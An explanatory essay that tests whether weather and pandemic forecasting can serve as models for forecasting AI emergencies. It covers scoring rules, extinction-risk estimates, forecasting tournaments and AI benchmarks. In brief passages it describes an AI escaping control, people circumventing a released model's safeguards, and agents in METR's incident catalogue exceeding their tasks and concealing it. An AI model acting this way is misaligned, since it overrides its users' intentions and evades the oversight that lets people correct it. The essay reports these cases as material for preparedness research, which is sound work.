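# Where weather and pandemic precedents break down for AI emergencies

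## Why weather and epidemic forecasting are taken as models for AI emergencies

Weather services and epidemic forecasters estimate, every day or every week, how dangerous weather or an epidemic is likely to develop, so that governments, hospitals and households can act in time. Both rely on instruments that collect data even when there is no emergency, models that run on a schedule, and staff who compare each forecast with what happened. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed similar arrangements for emergencies caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them name weather forecasting or pandemic preparedness as a model.

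An AI emergency is an event in which AI systems cause or threaten severe harm and people have only hours to weeks to decide what to do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company publishes the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which anyone can then copy and run). Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the model's safeguards, so that people with little expertise can get help making biological weapons. By then, nobody can take the weights back. Wasil and colleagues think the US government might have only days or weeks to respond in an emergency.

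### Terms, with rain as the example

A forecast is a statement, usually with a probability, of what will happen, such as a 30% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow. A projection is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. For example, a council makes a projection when it works out how deep the water in the high street would be if 40 millimetres of rain fell while the drains were blocked. It isn't predicting whether that rain will fall. Reich (2021) points out in *How to Forecast a Pandemic* that forecasts are easy to compare with later events, whereas projections are harder to evaluate. The assumptions behind a projection seldom come true exactly.

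Verification is the comparison of forecasts with what then happened. The Leeds forecast can be checked against the rain gauge tomorrow night, but one reading is almost no evidence of its quality, because a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The forecaster has to collect all the days on which she gave 30% and count the wet ones. If about three in ten were wet, her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every morning will be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be wet. Forecasters therefore also measure skill, which is how much better a forecast scores than a simple baseline, such as "tomorrow will be like today".

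An ensemble is a group of forecasts that a forecaster combines into one. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) illustrates the method with a 36-hour rain forecast for the United Kingdom. The forecaster starts with the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, makes many copies, each altered slightly within the known margin of error, and runs the model forward from every copy. If rain falls on Leeds in 15 out of 50 runs, the chance of rain there is roughly 30%, though in practice the forecaster also smooths the result over neighbouring places. Epidemiologists mostly use "ensemble" to mean a combination of forecasts from separate teams with separate models. In both cases, the spread of the forecasts is a measure of uncertainty, and averaging them cancels errors only where they err in different directions.

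### What each field had built

At the start of the twentieth century, Abbe and Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by solving the equations of physics forward in time from the current state of the atmosphere. Bauer and colleagues call this audacious, because there were few routine observations and no computers. Richardson's early attempt at a simplified calculation had limited success. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, John von Neumann later recognised weather as an ideal problem for a computer, and Jule Charney led the team that made the first computer forecasts. Those forecasts, made at Princeton in 1950, were of weather that had already happened. The first real-time forecasts were made in Stockholm in 1954, and computers were not fast enough to solve the full set of equations until the 1970s.

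Improving the observations and the methods for using them took as long. Weather services now draw on satellites as well as ground stations, and they combine the readings with the forecast model through data assimilation. A recent short-range forecast supplies a first guess of the weather over a window such as twelve hours. The computer measures the gap between that guess and the observations, adjusts the guess to shrink the gap while keeping it physically consistent, and starts the next forecast from the corrected state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using the four-dimensional version of this method daily in 1997. Bauer and colleagues say it took more than ten years to develop and first implement.

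Weather services compare forecasts with outcomes daily and worldwide, which lets them trace a bad forecast to its cause and learn where better observations would help. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers followed the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to the observed state, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

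Forecasters predict hurricanes with the same instruments and models they use for ordinary weather, so the system has been tested on thousands of uneventful days before a hurricane arrives. This is the most attractive feature of the weather precedent, and the hardest to reproduce for AI emergencies, which have no routine version.

Routine epidemic forecasting began much later. Since 2013, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run annual influenza forecasting challenges, in which teams predict measures such as the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. Governments also coordinated forecasting efforts for dengue, Ebola, Zika and chikungunya. This work led to the forecast hub, a central collection to which independent teams submit predictions of the same quantities, for the same places and weeks, in one file format.

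*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a hub works. Each team submits up to 23 quantiles for each target. A quantile is a point on the predicted distribution. For example, if a team's 5% quantile is 100 deaths, the team thinks there is a 5% chance that the true count will be below 100. A program rejects files that break the rules, for instance by predicting negative deaths. The hub then combines the teams' forecasts quantile by quantile. The European organisers first used the mean, but switched to the median in July 2021 after finding that a few extreme submissions made the combined forecast far too uncertain.

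The format, the practice of combining models, and a community of modellers who had worked together all existed before COVID-19, but the American hub did not. The CDC and Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it on 6 April 2020, when the pandemic was well under way. Later that month, only four models were supplying the death forecasts that researchers went on to evaluate. By May 2022, the hub had gathered more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The European hub began formal collection in March 2021. In England, government and academic modellers produced their own combined projections, as *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* describes.

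The institutions behind the two fields also differ. Coughlan de Perez, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiological versus meteorological forecasts*, note that weather services have clear mandates to predict temperature and rain, whereas the leading COVID-19 models were spread across several universities and nobody had a clear duty to build, run and maintain models for decision-makers. The claim that epidemic forecasting was "built before it was needed" is therefore truer of its template than of the service itself.

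### The record in weather

Meteorologists often score forecasts on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five kilometres up, because this height reflects the large-scale flow of air. They correlate the predicted departures from normal with the actual ones. They consider a forecast useful if the correlation is above 60% and highly accurate if it is above 80%. Bauer and colleagues report that, by this measure, skill at three to ten days ahead has grown by about one day per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005.

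Other figures match that pace. Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, had already measured a gain of about one day over a decade in the northern hemisphere. Researchers quoted by Big Think say the modern five-day forecast is as good as the one-day forecast was in 1980, a gain of four days in about forty years. They put the limit of useful forecasts at nine to ten days.

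Forecasts of dangerous weather have also improved. Forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path and strengthening eight days ahead in 2012, and the 2010 Russian heatwave one to two weeks ahead. No institution can remove the limits on how far ahead forecasts can reach, because small errors in the starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events and at one to two weeks for reliable prediction of high-impact weather. Forecasts of extreme weather are also harder to verify than forecasts of ordinary days because extremes are rarer.

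### The record in COVID-19

The evaluations of the COVID-19 hubs all use a "no change" baseline, which takes the latest weekly count as its central prediction for each of the next four weeks, with an uncertainty range around it. They score each forecast on how close it came and how narrow its range was, then divide that score by the baseline's. A ratio below 1 means the forecast did better than the baseline.

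The combined, or ensemble, forecast of COVID-19 deaths in the United States did well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 models at one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had 39% less error than a baseline that predicted no change, and it was the only model to beat that baseline in every location. Only 18 of the 28 models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline overall. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true figure 90% of the time, compared with little more than 30% for some individual teams. Across teams that covered all fifty states, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts.

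*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for case forecasts at state level and 11 at national level, though its abstract describes "most" case forecasts more favorably. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% ranges contained the true count less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, actual cases fell outside the 95% range in most places at every forecast horizon.

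Deaths are easier to predict than cases, partly because they lag behind infections, and this month's cases already indicate much of next month's death toll. But cases would be more useful to forecast for early warning because they come earlier, as Lopez and colleagues say.

Forecasts in Europe followed much the same pattern. Sherratt and colleagues collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries over 52 weeks, again at one to four weeks ahead, and evaluated 29 of the models against the ensemble. A score below 1 beats assuming no change. The ensemble's median score was 0.71, while the participating models' was 1.04, so the typical submission was slightly worse than assuming no change. For cases, the ensemble's score worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four, losing most of its advantage. For deaths, it moved only from 0.69 to 0.76. Their explanation is that one COVID-19 infection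 typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast beyond two weeks holds only if transmission and testing both stay steady.

Conditions often changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and all these forecasts were weakest at turning points. In the United States, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some state-level waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers 15 models run in early 2021, found that the rebound in cases caused by the Alpha variant was hard to predict, even though policy in both countries was fairly stable. Combining models could not fix this, because when nearly all of them lag behind the curve, their average lags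 too.

Cramer and colleagues also caution against judging forecasts on turning points alone, because a model that predicted dramatic change every week would score well even if it was usually wrong. The caution is fair, but average scores come largely from weeks in which trends continued, and the hard decisions tend to come when a trend breaks. Average scores are therefore a poor guide for people using forecasts in an emergency. These evaluations also measure only accuracy, not whether the forecasts helped hospitals or governments make better decisions.

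### Proposals to carry the lesson to AI

*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, borrows most closely from meteorology. It describes a tool for "ambient superforecasting", which Forethought hopes could make general forecasting "as much of a science as weather forecasting is today". A user would type an ordinary question about the future. The system would turn it into several precise questions whose answers will eventually be known, look up how often similar things have happened, search for further evidence, and return probabilities with an explanation. One companion tool would generate many possible scenarios for a proposed decision, and another would analyse public information about what powerful actors are doing and why.

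Forethought argues for optimism on the grounds that questions resolve, so forecasts can be scored and developers can train a system on its own record. In the same document, it concedes that past frequencies help least with some of the questions that matter most, and that no one can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. This concession matters because an AI emergency is likely to raise such questions.

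Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives a reason to start early. When AI progresses quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it is meant to help with. Developers could have forecasting tools ready sooner by preparing data, tests and user interfaces in advance, without the wide agreement that slowing a dangerous technology might require.

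Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) propose a different kind of early warning in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. They want to speed up the flow of information about dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping with weapons. "Finders" (company staff, government testers and independent researchers) would discover and report a capability, "coordinators" would sort the reports and pass them on, and "defenders" could then act, for example by restricting access to the model or preparing countermeasures. The coordinating office would be part of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with 15 staff and a first-year budget of $8 million to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year.

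This plan is based on cybersecurity practice, where researchers report software flaws privately so that someone can fix them before they become public. It involves little forecasting, because finders would report capabilities they had already seen in a model, so that defenders learn of them before the public or an attacker does. The plan resembles the parts of a weather service that collect observations and pass on warnings, and it would be useful even if no one could estimate the probability of an emergency next month.

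Wasil and colleagues combine elements of both approaches. They propose a US government unit for AI emergencies, inspired by the White House office for pandemic preparedness, which would forecast capabilities relevant to security, talk regularly with the leading developers, write response plans and alert the president's advisers when something goes wrong. They also propose inspectors inside AI companies, a hotline with expert staff, and regular drills. They base their analysis on three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign state's theft of a model's weights, and the biological weapons case described above. For each, they ask how officials would detect the threat, report it to their superiors and respond. They decline to estimate how likely the underlying assumptions are, arguing that a plausible threat to national security deserves preparation.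 Forecasting is one of the unit's several duties, and much of the rest is planning that could go ahead without forecasts.

### The argument from precedent

None of these authors presents the appeal to weather and epidemics as a formal argument, and the Federation memo does not make the appeal at all. Written out in steps, the argument would be as follows.

1. Weather services and epidemic forecasters built data systems, models and scoring routines before the crises in which people needed them.
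2. When storms and outbreaks came, those preparations produced forecasts with measurable skill, early enough for people to act on them.
3. AI emergencies resemble storms and outbreaks in the respects that made such forecasts possible.
4. So if governments and researchers build the corresponding systems for AI now, they can expect useful forecasts when an AI emergency comes.

The historical steps in the argument are sound for weather but need to be narrowed for epidemics. The American hub opened after the pandemic had begun, and it predicted deaths well a few weeks ahead but predicted cases poorly when waves were growing. The hubs also forecast the course of an event already known to be under way, so their scores are not evidence that anyone could have predicted the arrival of the virus.

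The claim of resemblance carries most of the weight, and it is really a bundle of claims. Forecasting of the kind that weather services practise depends on at least five conditions:

1. Events recur often enough for forecasters to score their predictions and learn from the scores.
2. The next event resembles past ones, or obeys laws that forecasters already know.
3. Publishing a forecast does not change the outcome in ways that forecasters cannot model.
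4. Those who hold the data do not gain by distorting it.
5. The instruments and the analysts are independent of the thing that they study.

Weather comes close to meeting all five. A service can score its forecasts every day, and the equations of fluid motion and heat will be the same next year, even if modellers have to approximate processes too small for their grids. Reich notes that weather forecasts do not affect the weather. The owner of a rain gauge ordinarily gains little from a false reading, and the gauge works whether or not a storm is coming. Weather falls slightly short because forecasters score predictions against the "analysis", their best reconstruction of what the atmosphere did, which they build partly from earlier short-range forecasts. The model therefore has some influence on the standard used to judge it, but a steady supply of outside observations limits that influence.

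Epidemics meet the conditions only in part. Seasonal influenza recurs every year, but COVID-19 had only a small number of waves. Millions of COVID-19 predictions were scored, but they carry much less information than their number suggests, because the waves were few and errors in neighbouring weeks and states tended to be correlated. Even a recurring disease can be hard to forecast. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* mentions a comparison for West Nile virus in the United States in which the historical average beat the ensemble and most of the models.

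Epidemiologists know in outline how infections spread, but they have no equations for human behaviour comparable to those for fluid motion. New variants, vaccination and waning immunity changed the relation between infections, cases and deaths while the European hub was running. Only seven of the 28 American models of deaths explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. *Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, names human behaviour as one of the fundamental differences that make disease harder to forecast than weather. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, since an alarming outbreak forecast may prompt measures that prove it wrong.

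The data are weaker too. Health authorities report late, revise their figures, and sometimes enter weeks of old deaths at once. Sherratt and colleagues discarded forecasts made around any count that a later revision changed by more than 5%. These problems come mostly from overworked reporting systems. That is less serious than a data holder profiting from false numbers, though a government that fears blame for an outbreak may have reasons to undercount.

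Epidemic data are also not fully independent of the epidemic. A surge in infections can overwhelm testing, so case counts tend to become less reliable just when they matter. Of the 28 American models of deaths, 24 took reported cases as an input, so a fault in the case data could mislead most of them at once. But epidemiologists do not have to rely on the virus to read the test results, whereas investigators of an AI incident may have to do something like that if they use AI systems to sift the evidence.

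## Repeated events and the scoring of forecasts

Weather forecasters learn from their scores once they have enough forecasts to rule out luck. Suppose it rained on 45 of the 100 days on which a forecaster gave a 30% chance. Luck alone would rarely push the count more than about nine above the expected 30, so she can conclude that she is underestimating the chance of rain and look for the cause. If she had only ten such days, she could learn almost nothing from four or five wet ones.

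A long record also lets a weather service run two versions of a model side by side and keep the better one, and it lets users judge how much to trust a forecast. A hospital manager, for instance, could learn from the American COVID-19 hub's record to plan on slightly wider ranges for deaths than the published ones, and not to rely on case forecasts while a wave is growing. Nobody planning for an AI emergency has a record like this, and building one would take a very long time.

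### How long a quiet record takes to mean anything

Suppose an agency announces that the chance of an AI emergency is 5% in every period, and then no emergency comes. If the agency is right, the chance of getting through n periods without an emergency is 0.95 to the power n. After ten periods this is still 60%, so ten quiet periods are no reason to doubt the agency. It falls below 5%, a common threshold for rejecting a claim, only at the 59th period. Rejecting a claimed chance of 1% takes 299 quiet periods. (Dividing three by the claimed probability gives nearly the same answers.)

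With independent daily forecasts, 59 periods take about two months and 299 take about ten months, but with annual forecasts they take 59 and 299 years. Issuing the AI forecast daily would not shorten the wait, because the models, safeguards and attackers are nearly the same from one day to the next, which makes sixty consecutive days without an event closer to one observation than to sixty.

Even 59 years might not be long enough to reject the 5% claim. If the true chance is 1% a year, there is still a 45% chance of at least one emergency in that time, and a single emergency would prevent the rejection even though the claimed chance is five times too high. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant for decades, which is hard to believe given how fast AI changes.

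### What scores can detect

The Brier score is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the squared error in her probability.

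Under squared-error scoring, forecasting 5% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.04 squared, or 0.0016, to the expected penalty. Forecasting 54% when the true probability is 50% adds the same amount. A government would hardly act differently on 54% than on 50%, but a fivefold error in the chance of a disaster could change its whole preparedness budget.

The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is more sensitive here. Stating 5% when the true probability is 1% raises the average penalty by about 0.025, nearly eight times the increase of about 0.003 from stating 54% when the true probability is 50%. Stating 1% when the true probability is 5% raises it more, by about 0.041, and a forecaster who states 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

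Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. But averaging scores across rare and ordinary events can still hide skill on the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the others scores about 0.125. Someone with no special insight into the rare events could match her by sorting the even-odds questions into some with a 72% chance and some with a 28% chance. Their overall scores would not show which of them to consult about disasters.

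One remedy is to assess forecasts of extremes separately. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops a way to check whether the stated probabilities of extreme outcomes are reliable. This works for rainfall or wind, which have long records. However, according to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

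Mistakes in recording outcomes make forecasts of rare events even harder to score. Suppose 2% of questions are given the wrong answer because the wording was ambiguous or the evidence was poor. For events with a 50% chance, the errors cancel out and the recorded frequency stays at 50%, but for events with a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. A forecaster who correctly said 1% would then seem to have underestimated the danger threefold.

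### The case against extinction probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to the extreme case of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a state owes an explanation to people whose freedom it restricts, so officials who act on a probability must be able to say where it came from. Restricting the open release of AI models, for instance, would disadvantage everyone who benefits from them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private companies.

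Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction, by deduction or by appeal to her own judgement. Induction relies on how often something happened in similar past cases, known as the reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different definition of "similar" might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

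Deduction requires a trusted model of how an event comes about. Asteroid impacts are an exception in having one. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as size increases and extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and governance. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need from assumptions about the brain, but these estimates don't address the loss of control.

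Narayanan and Kapoor regard subjective estimates as guesses unless the forecaster has one of the other two kinds of support. She might still ask to be trusted because of her past accuracy, and they respond with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true figure is lower. Each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

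These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, which means that luck on ordinary questions obscures the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such overestimates are "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong mathematically, but it holds in practice because no forecasting tournament has close to 100,000 questions.

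They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is tiny or moderate loses more by going too low. Election results would soon reveal biases like these in election forecasts, but there are no extinctions to compare with the estimates.

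### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor take much of their evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The institute and Bridget Williams report that the 169 participants included 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-range questions) and 80 experts. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the tournament rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

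Most of the important questions would not resolve for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, is based on the idea that someone who thinks hard about a question will move towards the truth and expect others to do the same. Researchers have found that it works as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for forecasts of extinction, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. They add that participants in a future tournament could copy the published medians from this one.

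The two groups remained far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published chart.

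Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The selection of participants may explain some of the gap. In comments under the announcement, one reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. Another pointed to a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament. In that survey, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of this effect had surprised the team, but he expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants.

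By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Their median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and may have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

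The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that changed slowly. A rule that always predicts "no disaster" will do well until one happens, so its success is weak evidence about whether a disaster is coming.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of forecasting argue that officials have to judge likelihood somehow, and that using words such as "serious" or "unlikely" only hides the judgement. With a number, two people can at least see how much they disagree and whether either has changed her mind. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people interpret numbers as differently as they interpret words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider a figure about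 a thousand times lower optimistic.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either, and that a sound policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for bans, but it is a much weaker objection to drills, hotlines or a team of officials on call, which restrict almost nobody and make up much of what Wasil and colleagues propose.

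The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) restates the objection in terms of what could prove an estimate wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. If he had doubled the figure, anyone could have caught the mistake by checking the records. But if someone gives a 30% chance of extinction and AI turns out well, they can say that their estimate left a 70% chance of survival.

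A single 30% forecast of rain can't be tested either. But a rain forecaster makes hundreds of such forecasts, as the Cosmos Institute recognises, and there is no comparable set for extinction. Still, the objection doesn't apply equally to every estimate. If someone claims a 50% chance of disaster in each coming year, five quiet years would be strong evidence against her, because they would have only a 3% chance if she were right. Small annual probabilities can't be tested this way, and planners usually have to deal with those.

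The best-supported reply is that AI now produces plenty of events against which people can score forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. They think forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, are useful, and that accuracy on some milestones is a reason to trust a forecaster on others.

### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

AI developers and researchers regularly measure new models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast the scores would rise. They forecast results on three language and mathematics benchmarks, and the date when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across these four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in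 July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%. The same general improvement in language models drove all four results, so the four forecasting failures are not independent.

Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. The tournament's participants expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. A planner therefore can't correct forecasts by assuming that all technology will arrive earlier than predicted.

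People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) reviews a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
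| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was close on mathematics and machine learning and too high on software repairs. It was 20 points too low on cybersecurity, the benchmark in the table most relevant to an emergency. Revenue was almost double the forecast. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

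The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

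Events have overtaken more recent forecasts even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

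That error is in the same direction as the tournament's, but the benchmark is a coarse measure. A reader pointed out that it contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a system that scores 33% could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The reader added that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI had already solved.

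A second case doesn't depend on that benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete 80% of the time, in the hours they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened in April 2026. In the survey, which ran into May, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecasts may still turn out too low or roughly right, but most of the progress they predicted by the end of the year had happened within weeks of the survey opening.

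### Counting incidents and near misses

Incident counts come closer to measuring harm than benchmarks of what AI systems can do, and other industries have used them well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operators collect reports of accidents and near misses, which investigators can study one at a time or in aggregate. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters and may have the same causes.

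The nearest equivalent for AI is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR grades each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

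The count of 44 cases cannot serve as an incident rate. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, picking those it found most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Companies shared another two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, and 21 of those cases were in Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes rather than how its models behave. There is also no count of the tasks that agents performed without trouble. If next year's catalogue has 88 cases, agents may have become more dangerous or more numerous, or companies may have reported more.

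Suppose, generously, that the 44 cases were a random sample of near misses and that each had the same chance of becoming a disaster. Since none did, we could rule out only chances above about 6.6% per near miss. We could not distinguish a 1% chance from zero with 44 cases, yet a 1% chance would be alarming if agents had thousands of near misses a year. Many of the cases also happened during tests, where agents had less to damage.

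Better records would help with part of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). If companies also reported how many tasks their agents had carried out, analysts could calculate an incident rate and forecast it every month. To estimate the chance of a disaster from that rate, they would still need to know how the frequency of incidents varies with their size, as asteroid researchers do for asteroids, and nobody has established such a relation for AI incidents.

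Financial losses are another possible series. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. At most one of these projections can be tested, because each assumes a different pace of AI progress. The series also gains only one value a year and includes crimes unrelated to AI.

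### What accuracy on these series shows about emergencies

The 2022 tournament gives planners little reason to expect that forecasters who do well on benchmarks also judge disasters well. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Nobody yet knows whose estimates are right, but listening only to the most accurate participants would not have narrowed the disagreement. In the 2025 survey, too, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

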